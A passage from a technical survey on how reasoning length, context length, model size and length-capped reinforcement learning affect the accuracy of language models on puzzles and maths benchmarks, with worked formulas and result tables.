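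At $p = 0.92$ and $k = 3$, the chance of a correct move is 99.93%, and at $k = 6$ the error rate falls below one in two million. But voting makes a model that is usually wrong even less accurate. At $p = 0.4$ and $k = 3$, it lowers the chance of a correct move from 40% to 23%.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave o4-mini, GPT-5.2 and two open reasoning models the optimal strategy for each puzzle and had them make one move per call. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 discs, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every step. On Checkers Jumping, most steps were almost free of errors, but o4-mini was wrong more than half the time at a few hard ones. With 12 counters on each side, it solved the puzzle in 16% of attempts with voting and never without it.

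Even with a plan in the prompt, execution can fail in more than one way. In most of the errors on Checkers Jumping, the model picked the right move but miscopied the board, for example by dropping one red counter from a long row of them. Hanoi discs are easier to copy because they have different numbers, and most errors on that puzzle came from choosing the wrong move.

Cutting the task into single moves also removed context that could have helped. On a board with 15 counters per side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right only half the time when the call began there, but always got it right when the call began two steps earlier and continued through that step. Pushkin and Abbé therefore let the model write eight moves ahead whenever its single-move answers disagreed, and they combined the results from neighbouring starting points. This raised o4-mini's success rate with 12 counters per side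 from 16% to 56%.

The method used about 5.6 million tokens for a 168-move solution, compared with 1.3 million for voting alone. Writing out the same solution once would take a few thousand tokens. Splitting a task into short calls lets it exceed any context window or output cap, but the reliability comes from using far more tokens in total.

### Puzzle results from 2026

In tests without tools, newer models still fail, though at larger puzzle sizes than older ones. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, gave six models nine kinds of puzzle at multiple levels of difficulty, in some cases six or more. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. On the Tower of Hanoi, all six models passed the first two levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed the fourth.

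No model was best at everything. GPT-5 Pro solved logic puzzles up to level 6, while most of the others failed from level 3 onward. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only one to solve a Rubik's Cube at level 6. Nearly all of the models failed at Sudoku at every level.

Utsho and colleagues conclude that the models rely on brittle shortcuts, because a model that really follows an algorithm should get worse gradually. This argument fails at least for the Tower of Hanoi, where even a steady error rate produces a sharp drop in performance. Their results also don't settle how much the token limit matters, because they did not raise the budget for harder puzzles. They count a "collapse" whenever a model fails to produce a complete, readable solution within its budget, so some collapses could be truncated answers.

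All six models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was already in the Apple study. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do, especially with code. Pushkin and Abbé report a more lasting result. With their method, GPT-5.2 solved Checkers Jumping with 17 counters per side, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of attempts. The Apple paper had reported collapse on that puzzle at 24 moves.

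### How a filling window harms the work

A long task fills the context window as it proceeds, so context rot can begin long before the window is full. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether context rot has any cause besides the obvious one, that the model loses track of the relevant passage. They took short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text between the information and the question, leaving the problem itself unchanged.

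They checked separately whether the model could still find the information by asking it to repeat the problem word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B repeated 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge questions without error, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Replacing the irrelevant text with blank space reduced the harm but didn't remove it, even when the information was moved after the blank space, right next to the question.

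In the strictest version, the researchers blocked all attention to the padding, so the model attended to exactly the same tokens as in the short problem and only the distance between them changed.

| Task | Llama, no padding | Llama, 30,000 tokens | Mistral, no padding | Mistral, 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97% | 47% | 66% | 32% |
| Grade-school maths | 86% | 67% | 65% | 49% |
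| General knowledge | 63% | 42% | 54% | 42% |
| Programming | 57% | 7% | 35% | 27% |

Thirty thousand tokens fill less than a quarter of Llama's context window. Du and colleagues connect the decline to training, in which some distances between tokens occur much more often than others. If that is right, the size of the decline should vary between models depending on how they were trained.

The effect of added length varies by model and task. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on grade-school maths and at most about 3 on the other tasks, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the maths. The models tested date from 2024, and the two open ones have only 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the large losses in the table probably overstate the problem for current models. The running-total experiment also suggests this, because the largest models barely declined over 100 turns when their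 histories were error-free. But 100 turns of one word and one number fill only a small part of a context window.

Padding also differs from the text that builds up during real work, which consists of the model's own steps, including its mistakes. Pushkin and Abbé compared two ways of keeping that text short. In one, the model wrote as many moves as it could, then started again from the current position with an empty history. In the other, it made one move per call. Single moves were generally more reliable, so the shorter context didn't explain the whole benefit. The exception was GPT-5.2, which did better with restarts on larger puzzles, probably because they let it approach some hard steps from earlier, easier ones.

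Du and colleagues also tried a simple remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant information, then solves the problem in a new prompt that contains only the copy and the question. On grade-school maths with about 26,000 tokens of essays between the information and the question, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 36% to 67%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a harder test that required finding the answer among many documents. Like compaction, the method loses whatever the model leaves out.

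## Larger models against longer reasoning

A developer with computing power to spare can run a larger model or let a smaller one reason for longer. To compare the two, researchers usually count arithmetic operations. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with $P$ parameters that generates $L$ tokens performs about $2PL$ operations. For a model with 4 billion parameters that writes 32,000 tokens, that is

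$$2 \times (4 \times 10^9) \times 32{,}000 \approx 2.6 \times 10^{14}$$

A model with 32 billion parameters that writes 4,000 tokens needs the same number. In a mixture-of-experts model, $P$ counts only the parameters active on each token. The rule undercounts the computation in looped transformers because they use the same parameters several times per token.

It also leaves out attention, which makes the longer run more expensive than it looks. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, add the cost of computing attention and of reading the stored keys and values from memory. For a short prompt, their formula comes to roughly

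$$2PL + (r + I)\,D\,L^2$$

Here $D$ is the amount of key and value data the model stores per token, and $r$ is a constant that depends on the attention design. $I$ is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform in the time it takes to read one number from memory, which is large on modern hardware. For reasoning of more than about 4,000 tokens on a server that handles many requests at once, Sadhukhan and colleagues estimate that the second term is 10 to 1,000 times the first.

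Small models save less on this term than their size suggests. According to the memory figures in *Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-4B stores about 56% as much per token as Qwen3-32B, although it has only an eighth of the parameters. In the example above, the smaller model's run is eight times as long, so it reads about $0.56 \times 8^2 \approx 36$ times as much stored data.

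### A small model against one 14 times larger

The best-known comparison predates most reasoning models. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compares a model from Google's PaLM 2 family, given extra computation on competition maths problems, with a model about 14 times as large that answered each problem once. The smaller model, fine-tuned for the purpose, used the extra computation to revise its answers repeatedly or to search through possible solutions while a second model scored each step, rather than to write one longer chain of thought.

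Snell and colleagues also counted the cost of training, about six operations per parameter per token. A model $M$ times larger costs $M$ times as much both to train and to run. The small model can therefore multiply its ordinary computation per question by

$$M + 3\,\frac{D_{\text{train}}}{D_{\text{use}}}\,(M-1)$$

before its total cost catches up, where $D_{\text{train}}$ is the number of training tokens and $D_{\text{use}}$ the number it will generate over its lifetime. With $M = 14$, the multiplier is about 258 if the model generates 0.16 tokens for every training token, but only about 16 if it generates 22. A heavily used small model has much less room to make up for its size.

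The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions and when its expected use was light. The large model tended to do better on hard questions and under heavy use. On the hardest questions, extra computation barely helped the small model. Snell and colleagues ranked difficulty by how often the small model solved each question, so hard questions are those it rarely solved.

The comparison favors the small model because the large model had no extra computation, and the compute figures leave out the 2,048 attempts per question used for the ranking. Both models had also trained on the same amount of text. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) drops that restriction and chooses model size, training data and the number of attempts per question together. When the compute for repeated attempts is included, the best plan is a smaller model trained on far more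 text than standard training rules recommend. Longer training, as well as longer reasoning, can therefore make up for part of a small model's disadvantage in size.

### Comparisons with reasoning models

Kim and colleagues compared Qwen3 reasoning models on the AIME 2025 competition, with the same total memory for parameters and stored keys and values. They used budget forcing to fix the length of the reasoning. The larger model scored higher in both pairs below. The operation counts use the $2PL$ rule.

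| Total memory | Smaller model | Larger model | Operations, smaller | Operations, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 GB | 0.6B, 18,000 tokens | 1.7B, 6,000 tokens | $2.2 \times 10^{13}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{13}$ |
| 3.9 GB | 1.7B, 18,000 tokens | 4B, 10,000 tokens | $6.1 \times 10^{13}$ | $8.0 \times 10^{13}$ |

The first pair is nearly equal in operations as well as memory, so tripling the length of the reasoning didn't make up for using a model about a third of the size. The second pair is a less controlled comparison, because the larger model performs about 30% more operations and stores its parameters at lower precision.

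Longer reasoning became the better use of memory once a model's parameters took up more than about 4.2 GB, the size of Qwen3-4B at eight bits per parameter. With more than 10 GB of memory available, the best configurations used over 20,000 tokens of reasoning. Sadhukhan and colleagues found the same pattern on AIME 2024 with their own measure of resource use, but their threshold for Qwen3 was about 14 billion parameters. Only the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters benefited from more than 10,000 tokens. For distilled DeepSeek models, the threshold was 7 billion parameters. When the researchers counted operations alone, small models looked efficient over a much wider range, so in many cases the choice of measure determines whether a larger model or longer reasoning looks better.

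A larger model that doesn't reason at length can also use less computation than a smaller one that does. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that reasoning models write 7 to 15 times as much as ordinary models of the same size. At that rate, a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model would perform about three to six times as many operations per answer as an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model. The two reached similar accuracy on general multiple-choice tasks, and the larger one took a fifth as much computation to train. Sampling more from a small model also has a limit. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model stayed below the 64.3% that a 70-billion-parameter model reached with a plain chain of thought, even in configurations that used more computation. However, compressing the parameters may have hurt the small model more than the large one.

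Results are mixed for models that also process images. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that small models gain the most from extra computation. With it, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model often came close to a 32-billion-parameter one without it, and sometimes did better. *Rethinking Model Efficiency* (2026) finds that small models with long reasoning still perform worse than larger ones that answer briefly, and take longer to respond. The first paper's result includes voting over several attempts, which a single chain of reasoning doesn't involve.

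*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy in open reasoning models rises with computation and then levels off, and concludes that more computation can't make a model solve problems beyond its ability. This matches what Snell and colleagues saw on their hardest questions. A small model competes best with a large one on problems the small model already solves some of the time, when the large model isn't allowed to reason for long.

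### The best number of steps

Even when tokens cost nothing, more reasoning can lower accuracy. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, explain this with a simple model of a sum. The sum has $T$ additions, and the language model works through it in $N$ steps of $T/N$ additions each. A step can go wrong in two ways. The model may write down the wrong sub-problem, with probability $T/C$, where $C$ is a constant that represents the hardest sums it was trained to handle. Or it may solve the sub-problem wrongly, with probability $T/(NM)$, where $M$ measures its ability. If every step has to be right, the accuracy is, up to a constant factor,

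$$A(N) = \left[\left(1 - \frac{T}{C}\right)\left(1 - \frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^N$$

This is the step-error formula from the Tower of Hanoi, except that the accuracy of each step now depends on how finely the model divides the work. With $C = 1{,}200$, an invented value, the formula gives:

| Steps | $T=24$, $M=30$ | Abler model: $T=24$, $M=60$ | Harder sum: $T=48$, $M=30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.6% | 58.8% | 0% |
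| 2 | 34.6% | 61.5% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 37.8% | 59.6% | 11.9% |
| 7 | 37.1% | 57.5% | 12.2% |
| 12 | 34.3% | 52.2% | 11.0% |
| 24 | 27.3% | 41.1% | 7.2% |

Each column rises and then falls as the number of steps increases. When there are few steps, each one is too hard. Adding more makes each step easier but gives the model more chances to set up a sub-problem incorrectly. The best number of steps is 5 in the first column, 2 for the more capable model and 7 for the harder sum.

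To find the peak in general, write $u = T/(NM)$ for the chance of solving a sub-problem wrongly, and set the derivative of $\ln A(N)$ to zero:

$$\ln(1-u) + \frac{u}{1-u} = -\ln\left(1 - \frac{T}{C}\right)$$

The ability $M$ appears only inside $u$, so the best error rate per step is the same for every model. Since $N = T/(uM)$, a model that is twice as able should take half as many steps. A harder sum raises the right-hand side and with it the best $u$, but $u$ grows more slowly than $T$. For small error rates, $u \approx \sqrt{2T/C}$, which gives

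$$N^* \approx \frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\frac{TC}{2}}$$

The best number of steps therefore grows roughly with the square root of the difficulty, and the steps themselves get larger too.

The low percentages in the table show a weakness of this version. Halving a step halves its error rate but doubles the number of steps, so even with perfect sub-problems, accuracy can't exceed $e^{-T/M}$, or 45% in the first column. Splitting helps more if errors grow faster than step size, and Wu, Wang and colleagues extend their proof to such error functions. The formula also has no separate term for noticing and correcting mistakes, which reasoning models often do.

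Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. They treat reasoning as a series of choices that narrows $K$ possible answers down to one. Choosing among $m$ options has an error proportional to $m^{2/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in which the model's hidden states vary. Dividing the choice into $n$ equal steps gives a total error proportional to

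$$n\,K^{2/(dn)}$$

For 1,000 answers and $d = 2$, this is 1,000 with one step, about 19 with seven steps and about 28 with twenty. The minimum is at $n = (2/d)\ln K$. A more capable model should have more usable dimensions and so need fewer steps. Nadgir and colleagues criticise the other theory for assuming a particular link between error and difficulty, but they assume that the model can always identify which next steps are plausible.

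### Testing the inverted U

Wu, Wang and colleagues trained small networks on sums and used a special token to set the size of each step. On sums with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. Deeper networks were most accurate with fewer steps than shallower ones. Because the experimenters set the number of steps, this is good evidence that too many steps cause errors, at least when each step is arithmetic.

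Their evidence from full-sized models is weaker. They had Qwen2.5 models write 60 solutions of varying length to each of 30 hard maths problems. The best length fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 4 for the 72-billion-parameter model. Some lengths may look best by luck, because the 60 solutions were spread over many lengths. Steps also vary in their number of tokens, and a larger model may put more into each one.

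Other studies only compare the length of right and wrong answers, which can mislead. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right in 2,000 tokens and 30% of hard ones in 20,000. Long answers will be wrong more often, even if less reasoning would have made the model do worse on every hard question. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) finds a correlation of −0.576 between token count and accuracy on logic puzzles, and attributes it mainly to difficulty. Average length rose from 4,000–11,000 tokens on the easiest puzzles to 20,000–61,000 on the hardest, while GPT-5's accuracy fell from 84% to 6%.

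Comparing several answers to the same question removes this problem. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), the shortest chain for each maths question was right 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points more often than a random one, on average. The longest was right 5.4 to 18.8 points less often across all benchmarks. Unfinished chains didn't count, so truncation can't explain the gap.

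A chain's length could still be a symptom of a mistake rather than its cause. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) cites the hypothesis that a chain gets long when it starts with a mistake and the model struggles to recover. Cutting such a chain short wouldn't remove the mistake. The link between length and error supports sampling several chains and preferring the short ones, but it doesn't show that a model should stop sooner on any given chain.

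Researchers can also change the reasoning length through the prompt while keeping the questions the same. Nadgir and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B on two maths benchmarks and found the lowest error at intermediate lengths. For DeepSeek-V3 on AIME, they divided the problems into four groups by typical length, choosing the divisions that gave the clearest signal. Even so, the hardest group had no clear optimum. They acknowledge that these results don't prove a best length exists.

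The prediction that more capable models need less reasoning has mixed support. *When2Think* (2026) reports that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo-3 is more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter version and uses fewer tokens. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested five distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with up to 70 billion parameters, on more than 4,000 problems each. Larger models solved larger problems, but the length of their correct solutions hardly depended on model size. All five were trained on reasoning written by the same teacher model, so they may have copied its length even if another length would have suited them better. Both studies measured only the length of the reasoning that the models produced, which may not be the best length.

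### What extra tokens can and can't replace

Longer reasoning can partly substitute for a larger network, because the written tokens add sequential steps of computation and serve as working memory. A larger network can do more of this work within each forward pass, which fits the finding that latent planning grows with scale.

A model can calculate the product of two numbers it has never seen multiplied, but longer reasoning won't give it a compound's melting point if that fact is in neither its parameters nor the prompt. Snell and colleagues chose maths problems because they expected extra computation to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs.

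Some evidence for the difference comes from storing parameters at lower precision, which lets more of them fit in the same memory. Kim and colleagues found that this trade-off worsened results in maths. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B with eight bits per parameter beat Qwen3-14B with four, although both use about 9 GB. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, four bits generally worked best. The researchers suggest that calculation depends on the precision of the parameters and knowledge on their number.

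*1-Bit Wonder* (2026) compares three models that each use about 7.8 GB for their parameters, with 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, 12 billion at 4 bits and 31 billion at 1 bit. The 31-billion-parameter model did best on most tests of knowledge, reasoning and code. Since a one-bit parameter can't hold more than one bit of information, the result suggests that a 16-bit parameter normally stores far less usable knowledge than its size would allow, though it doesn't show how many facts each parameter stores. The larger model also does more computation per token, which may explain part of its lead, especially on reasoning and code.

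Reasoning can still raise scores on questions that require knowledge. *Exstill* (2026) cites Qwen3-4B scores on graduate-level science questions of 55.9 with reasoning and 41.7 without it. This gain doesn't show that reasoning supplied missing facts, because the questions also require the model to combine facts, and the model can rule out wrong options on a multiple-choice test. A better test would ask for single obscure facts without giving answer options.

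Perception seems to have a similar limit. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* reports that extra computation lowered scores on tests that only require a model to recognise what is in a picture. If the network missed a detail when it processed the image, reasoning about its own description is unlikely to recover it. A search tool can put missing facts into the context window, and a small model then only needs to use them.

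### Memory inside the network

A model can keep information in a recurrent state as well as in its parameters and the tokens it writes. Hybrid models replace most of their attention layers with recurrent layers, which compress earlier text into a state of fixed size. The remaining attention layers can still look up exact tokens.

In theory, such a state can replace written reasoning. Mia and Amini (2026), in *Forget Faster, Think Shorter*, cite a theorem by Steifer about a task that combines parity with looking up an item. A three-layer hybrid can solve it without writing any intermediate steps. A comparably narrow network with attention alone needs a chain of written steps that grows as a power of the input length. A purely recurrent network can't solve it with any chain unless its state can hold nearly the whole input.

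Mia and Amini's own experiment, from November 2026, changed how fast the state fades. They used Qwen3.5 models, in which three of every four layers are recurrent. At each token, a forget gate multiplies the old state by

$$\alpha = e^{-\lambda\delta}$$

where $\lambda$ is a decay rate fixed in training and $\delta$ depends on the input. They multiplied every decay rate by the same factor $\kappa$ and left all other parameters alone. If $\alpha$ is always 0.99, for example, half of a stored value remains after 69 tokens. With $\kappa = 2$, that takes about 34 tokens. The table shows the effect on 200 maths problems, with a limit of 34,000 tokens.

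| Model | Reasoning length, $\kappa = 0.5$ (slower forgetting) | Reasoning length, $\kappa = 2$ (faster forgetting) | Accuracy, $\kappa = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | +31.7% | −13.7% | +9.5 points |
| 4B | +55.4% | −12.2% | +0.5 points |
| 9B | +48.5% | −22.6% | +1.0 points |

Slower forgetting lengthened the reasoning on all three benchmarks and in both settings, even though a longer-lasting memory might be expected to save tokens by leaving the model less to write down. It also lowered accuracy in 17 of 18 cases. The 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 25.0% at $\kappa = 0.5$, and the number of its responses that got stuck in loops rose from 13 to 87.

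Accuracy was higher at $\kappa = 2$ mostly because the models finished more responses within the token limit. On the held-out MATH-500, the smallest model finished 79 of the 161 problems it had previously left incomplete. Its accuracy on finished responses fell from 97.6% to 94.1%, perhaps because it now finished harder problems. With a limit of 81,920 tokens, reasoning on MATH-500 was still about 20% to 24% shorter, and the researchers detected no change in accuracy.

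The experiment changed only the state's decay rate and not its size, so it doesn't show that a smaller memory is better. The models had also learned to work with a different rate. Old material that fades too slowly might interfere with new results, but Mia and Amini don't know why the length changes. Phrases that signal rechecking were about as frequent as before. Mia and Amini did not test random changes to the decay rates, a control that would help rule out a general effect of disturbing the network.

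Mia and Amini changed only 288 numbers in the 2-billion-parameter model. They also cite Weng and others, who found that storing the recurrent state at lower precision makes hybrid models reason for longer. The amount a model writes can therefore depend on how well it retains earlier text, even when its size and the question stay the same.

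## Training models to reason within a length limit

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers usually runs under a cap on output length, which developers set because long attempts take a lot of time and computation to generate. The cap also affects which attempts earn a reward, and so what the model learns about when to stop.

### How a cap enters the reward

In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts each problem several times, for example eight. A program gives a reward of 1 to each attempt that ends in the right answer and 0 to all the others, including those that hit the cap before answering. The method then compares each attempt with its group:

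$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose two of the eight attempts finish correctly, one finishes with a wrong answer and five hit the cap. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two correct attempts get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Training treats the five unfinished attempts like the wrong one, even if some of them would have reached the right answer a thousand tokens later. If all eight hit the cap, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

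Over thousands of problems, a length cap during training favours reasoning that finishes early. *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the cap as an implicit penalty on long attempts, which encourages a model to stop near its training cap even when it later has more room.

### A model that gets worse with more tokens

In *Budget Internalization* (November 2026), Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues measured what models lose through this training. They trained three small open models on DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 competition maths problems, with length caps deliberately set too short for the models' usual reasoning. They then tested them on AIME 2024 and 2025 under a range of limits, up to 64,000 tokens for Qwen and 16,000 for the other two. The table compares each trained model with its original version under the same limit, averaged over three training runs. The mean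 lengths are for the largest limit.

| Model | Training cap | Accuracy at the cap | Accuracy at the largest limit | Mean length, original | Mean length, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4,000 | +34.8 points | −30.2 points | 27,320 | 4,970 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8,000 | +42.4 | −24.6 | 27,320 | 6,220 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 1,000 | +10.9 | −24.8 | 6,850 | 1,050 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 2,000 | +14.8 | −20.6 | 6,850 | 1,900 |
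| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 1,000 | +23.3 | −25.4 | 6,110 | 1,010 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 2,000 | +12.6 | −13.1 | 6,110 | 1,970 |

In all 18 runs, the trained model did better than the original at a short token limit but worse at a long one, a reversal that Zavidnyi and colleagues call budget internalization. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the original Qwen model hits the limit on every AIME problem and gets almost nothing right, so learning to finish in time improves accuracy a lot. With 64,000 tokens, the original model solves more than three quarters of the problems and the trained one fewer than half, because the trained model stops after about 5,000 tokens on average even though it has room to continue. A developer who tested the trained model only at the training cap would miss this loss.

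The effect doesn't depend on training with maths. When the researchers trained the models on 104 kinds of automatically generated puzzles, Qwen's AIME accuracy rose by 31.1 points at 4,000 tokens and fell by 25.0 at 64,000. Nemotron gained only 0.6 points at its cap of 2,000 tokens but still lost 10.6 at 16,000.

In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters under caps of 8,000 and 24,000 tokens. With each cap, accuracy stopped rising once the model's reasoning reached about that length.

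### Smaller losses on science and code

The maths training also shortened the models' answers on GPQA-Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions, and on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, with a smaller loss of accuracy. Given 64,000 tokens, the Qwen model trained at 8,000 tokens scored 2.2 points below the original on science and 1.0 below it on code. Its average answer shrank from 11,150 to 4,560 tokens on science and from 38,320 to 8,310 on code. The model trained at 4,000 tokens lost about 9 points on each test, while Nemotron, trained at 2,000, gained 4 points on science.

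Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that these tasks often need less reasoning than the original models produce. This fits the science questions, since the original Qwen model finished 83% of its answers within 16,000 tokens. The result on code is harder to interpret because the original model still hadn't finished 45% of its answers at 64,000 tokens. It might have scored higher with more tokens, so the trained model's drop in score may be larger than it appears.

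### Whether the model only stops early

Part of the gain at small budgets comes from simply giving an answer. When the researchers applied budget forcing to the original Qwen model at 4,096 tokens, its score on the science questions rose from 4.0% to 60.3% without any training. Its AIME score rose only from 0.6% to 9.4%, while the model trained at 4,000 tokens scored about 35%. On hard maths, training therefore taught the model to make more progress in the same number of tokens.

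They also tried to undo the early stopping by deleting the trained model's final answer and the marker that ends its reasoning, adding "Wait" and having the model continue, up to four times. Under a 64,000-token limit, accuracy stayed the same on AIME and rose by 2.7 points on science and 5.0 on code. Under a 4,000-token limit, it fell by 36.1 points on AIME, presumably because the extra reasoning pushed the answers past the limit.

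Zavidnyi and colleagues conclude that training compresses the reasoning itself and doesn't only teach the model to stop. Their test supports this only weakly. On AIME, adding "Wait" made the trained model write only about 2,600 more tokens, although its answers were some 22,000 tokens shorter than the original model's. The model also had to continue from reasoning it had already finished, which may lead a model to just confirm its answer. The test shows that "Wait" doesn't bring back the long reasoning, but another 20,000 tokens of real exploration might still have helped.

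### What causes the loss

To find the cause, the researchers repeated the Qwen training with a cap of 8,000 tokens and changed one thing at a time. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates its own correct solutions, with examples of up to about 4,000 tokens. The table gives AIME accuracy.

| Training | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.2% | 78.8% |
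| Standard | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| Ignore unfinished attempts | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| Extra penalty near the cap | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Force an answer from unfinished attempts | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Easier problems (GSM8K) | 20.7% | 72.0% |
| Harder problems (Nemotron-RL-Math-v2) | 43.3% | 54.6% |
| Weak anchor to the original model | 47.1% | 56.2% |
| Strong anchor to the original model | 32.4% | 70.1% |
| Imitate naturally short solutions | 7.8% | 83.0% |
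| Imitate artificially shortened solutions | 18.5% | 40.4% |

The test has 60 problems and each row comes from one training run, so differences of a few points mean little.

Ignoring unfinished attempts removes the punishment for running long, but most of the accuracy loss remains. This is probably because only attempts shorter than 8,000 tokens earn a reward, so the model learns only from short successes. Forcing an answer lets long reasoning earn a reward too. When an attempt hit the cap, the software ended the reasoning and gave the model up to 120 more tokens to answer. The model then kept nearly all of its accuracy at 64,000 tokens, but its accuracy at 8,000 did not improve.

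The difficulty of the training problems matters because it determines how often attempts reach the length cap. The original model reached the 8,000-token cap on 24% of its attempts at GSM8K, 79% at DeepScaleR and 99% at the hardest set. Training on GSM8K did the least damage, as expected, but training on the hardest set did hardly more than training on DeepScaleR. If 99% of attempts reach the cap and these are spread evenly, about 92% of groups of eight contain no finished attempt ($0.99^8 \approx 0.92$). The model learns nothing from those groups, which may have limited the damage.

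The anchor is a penalty for moving the model's token probabilities away from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. A stronger anchor preserves more of the accuracy at 64,000 tokens but reduces the gain at 8,000.

GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its length, which strengthens the reward for short correct answers and weakens the penalty for long wrong ones. Dividing by a fixed number instead made little difference, changing accuracy by at most about two points at either limit.

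The imitation results show that reinforcement learning isn't needed for the effect. To make the artificially shortened examples, the researchers took attempts that ran past 4,000 tokens, cut the reasoning off at that point, forced an answer and kept the examples with correct answers. Training on these lowered accuracy at 64,000 tokens by 38.4 points, while training on naturally short solutions did no harm. Zavidnyi and colleagues say that the two sets differ only in whether the reasoning ended naturally, but the sets probably differ in difficulty too, since problems that the model solves in under 4,000 tokens tend to be easy. The model could have learned from the naturally short solutions to be brief on easy problems without becoming brief on hard ones.

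None of these changes kept both the full gain at the cap and the original accuracy at 64,000 tokens. The models are small, with four to five billion active parameters, and all the reinforcement learning used GRPO or a variant of it. It is still unknown whether much larger models internalize their caps in the same way.

### Penalties for length

A cap shortens reasoning as a side effect, but developers can also shorten it directly by subtracting a penalty for length from the reward. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) shows the trade-off between length and accuracy in models trained to make decisions. A penalty that began at 512 tokens roughly halved the length of the reasoning but lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 52.9%. Without a penalty, about a third of the responses failed to finish within 4,096 tokens. The developers chose a penalty that began at 3,072 tokens, which left about a tenth of the responses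 unfinished.

A uniform length penalty is also largest on the problems where long reasoning is most useful. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes methods that penalise length more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) mentions another approach, ThinkPrune, which lowers the token limit gradually during training.

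Length penalties can also make training fail. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, tried a reward that included a penalty equal to the response's length divided by the maximum length. The model learned to write as little as possible and its accuracy collapsed, even when accuracy counted five times as much as length. Part of the reason is that training compares a group of attempts at the same problem. When all the attempts are wrong, they differ mainly in length, so training favours the shortest wrong answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports the same kind of collapse and describes a remedy, GRPO-λ, which applies the penalty only to problems that the model already solves often enough.

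### Several problems in one budget

Yang, Ma and colleagues propose a method with no length penalty. They put three maths problems in one prompt and give the model 5,120 tokens to solve all of them. The reward depends on the share of correct answers and on whether the model writes them in the required format. A model that uses too many tokens on the first problem may have none left for the third.

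They trained two models this way and tested them on one problem at a time, with up to 32,768 tokens:

| Test | 1.5B model, accuracy | 1.5B model, tokens | 4B model, accuracy | 4B model, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% → 33.3% | 8,482 → 3,173 | 70.0% → 83.3% | 20,773 → 17,498 |
| AMC 2023 | 85.0% → 87.5% | 5,713 → 2,637 | 97.5% → 100% | 10,457 → 7,128 |
| Minerva | 43.4% → 48.5% | 5,413 → 2,494 | 66.2% → 68.4% | 4,576 → 3,338 |
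| MATH-500 | 91.4% → 87.6% | 3,099 → 1,868 | 97.0% → 97.4% | 5,136 → 3,713 |
| Olympiad | 62.1% → 62.9% | 7,017 → 2,969 | 83.3% → 85.2% | 13,069 → 10,717 |

The shorter reasoning that Yang, Ma and colleagues call a "free lunch" made the 1.5-billion-parameter model less accurate on AIME and MATH-500. The 4-billion-parameter model improved on all five tests, although some gains were tiny. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so even the 13.3-point gain there amounts to four problems.

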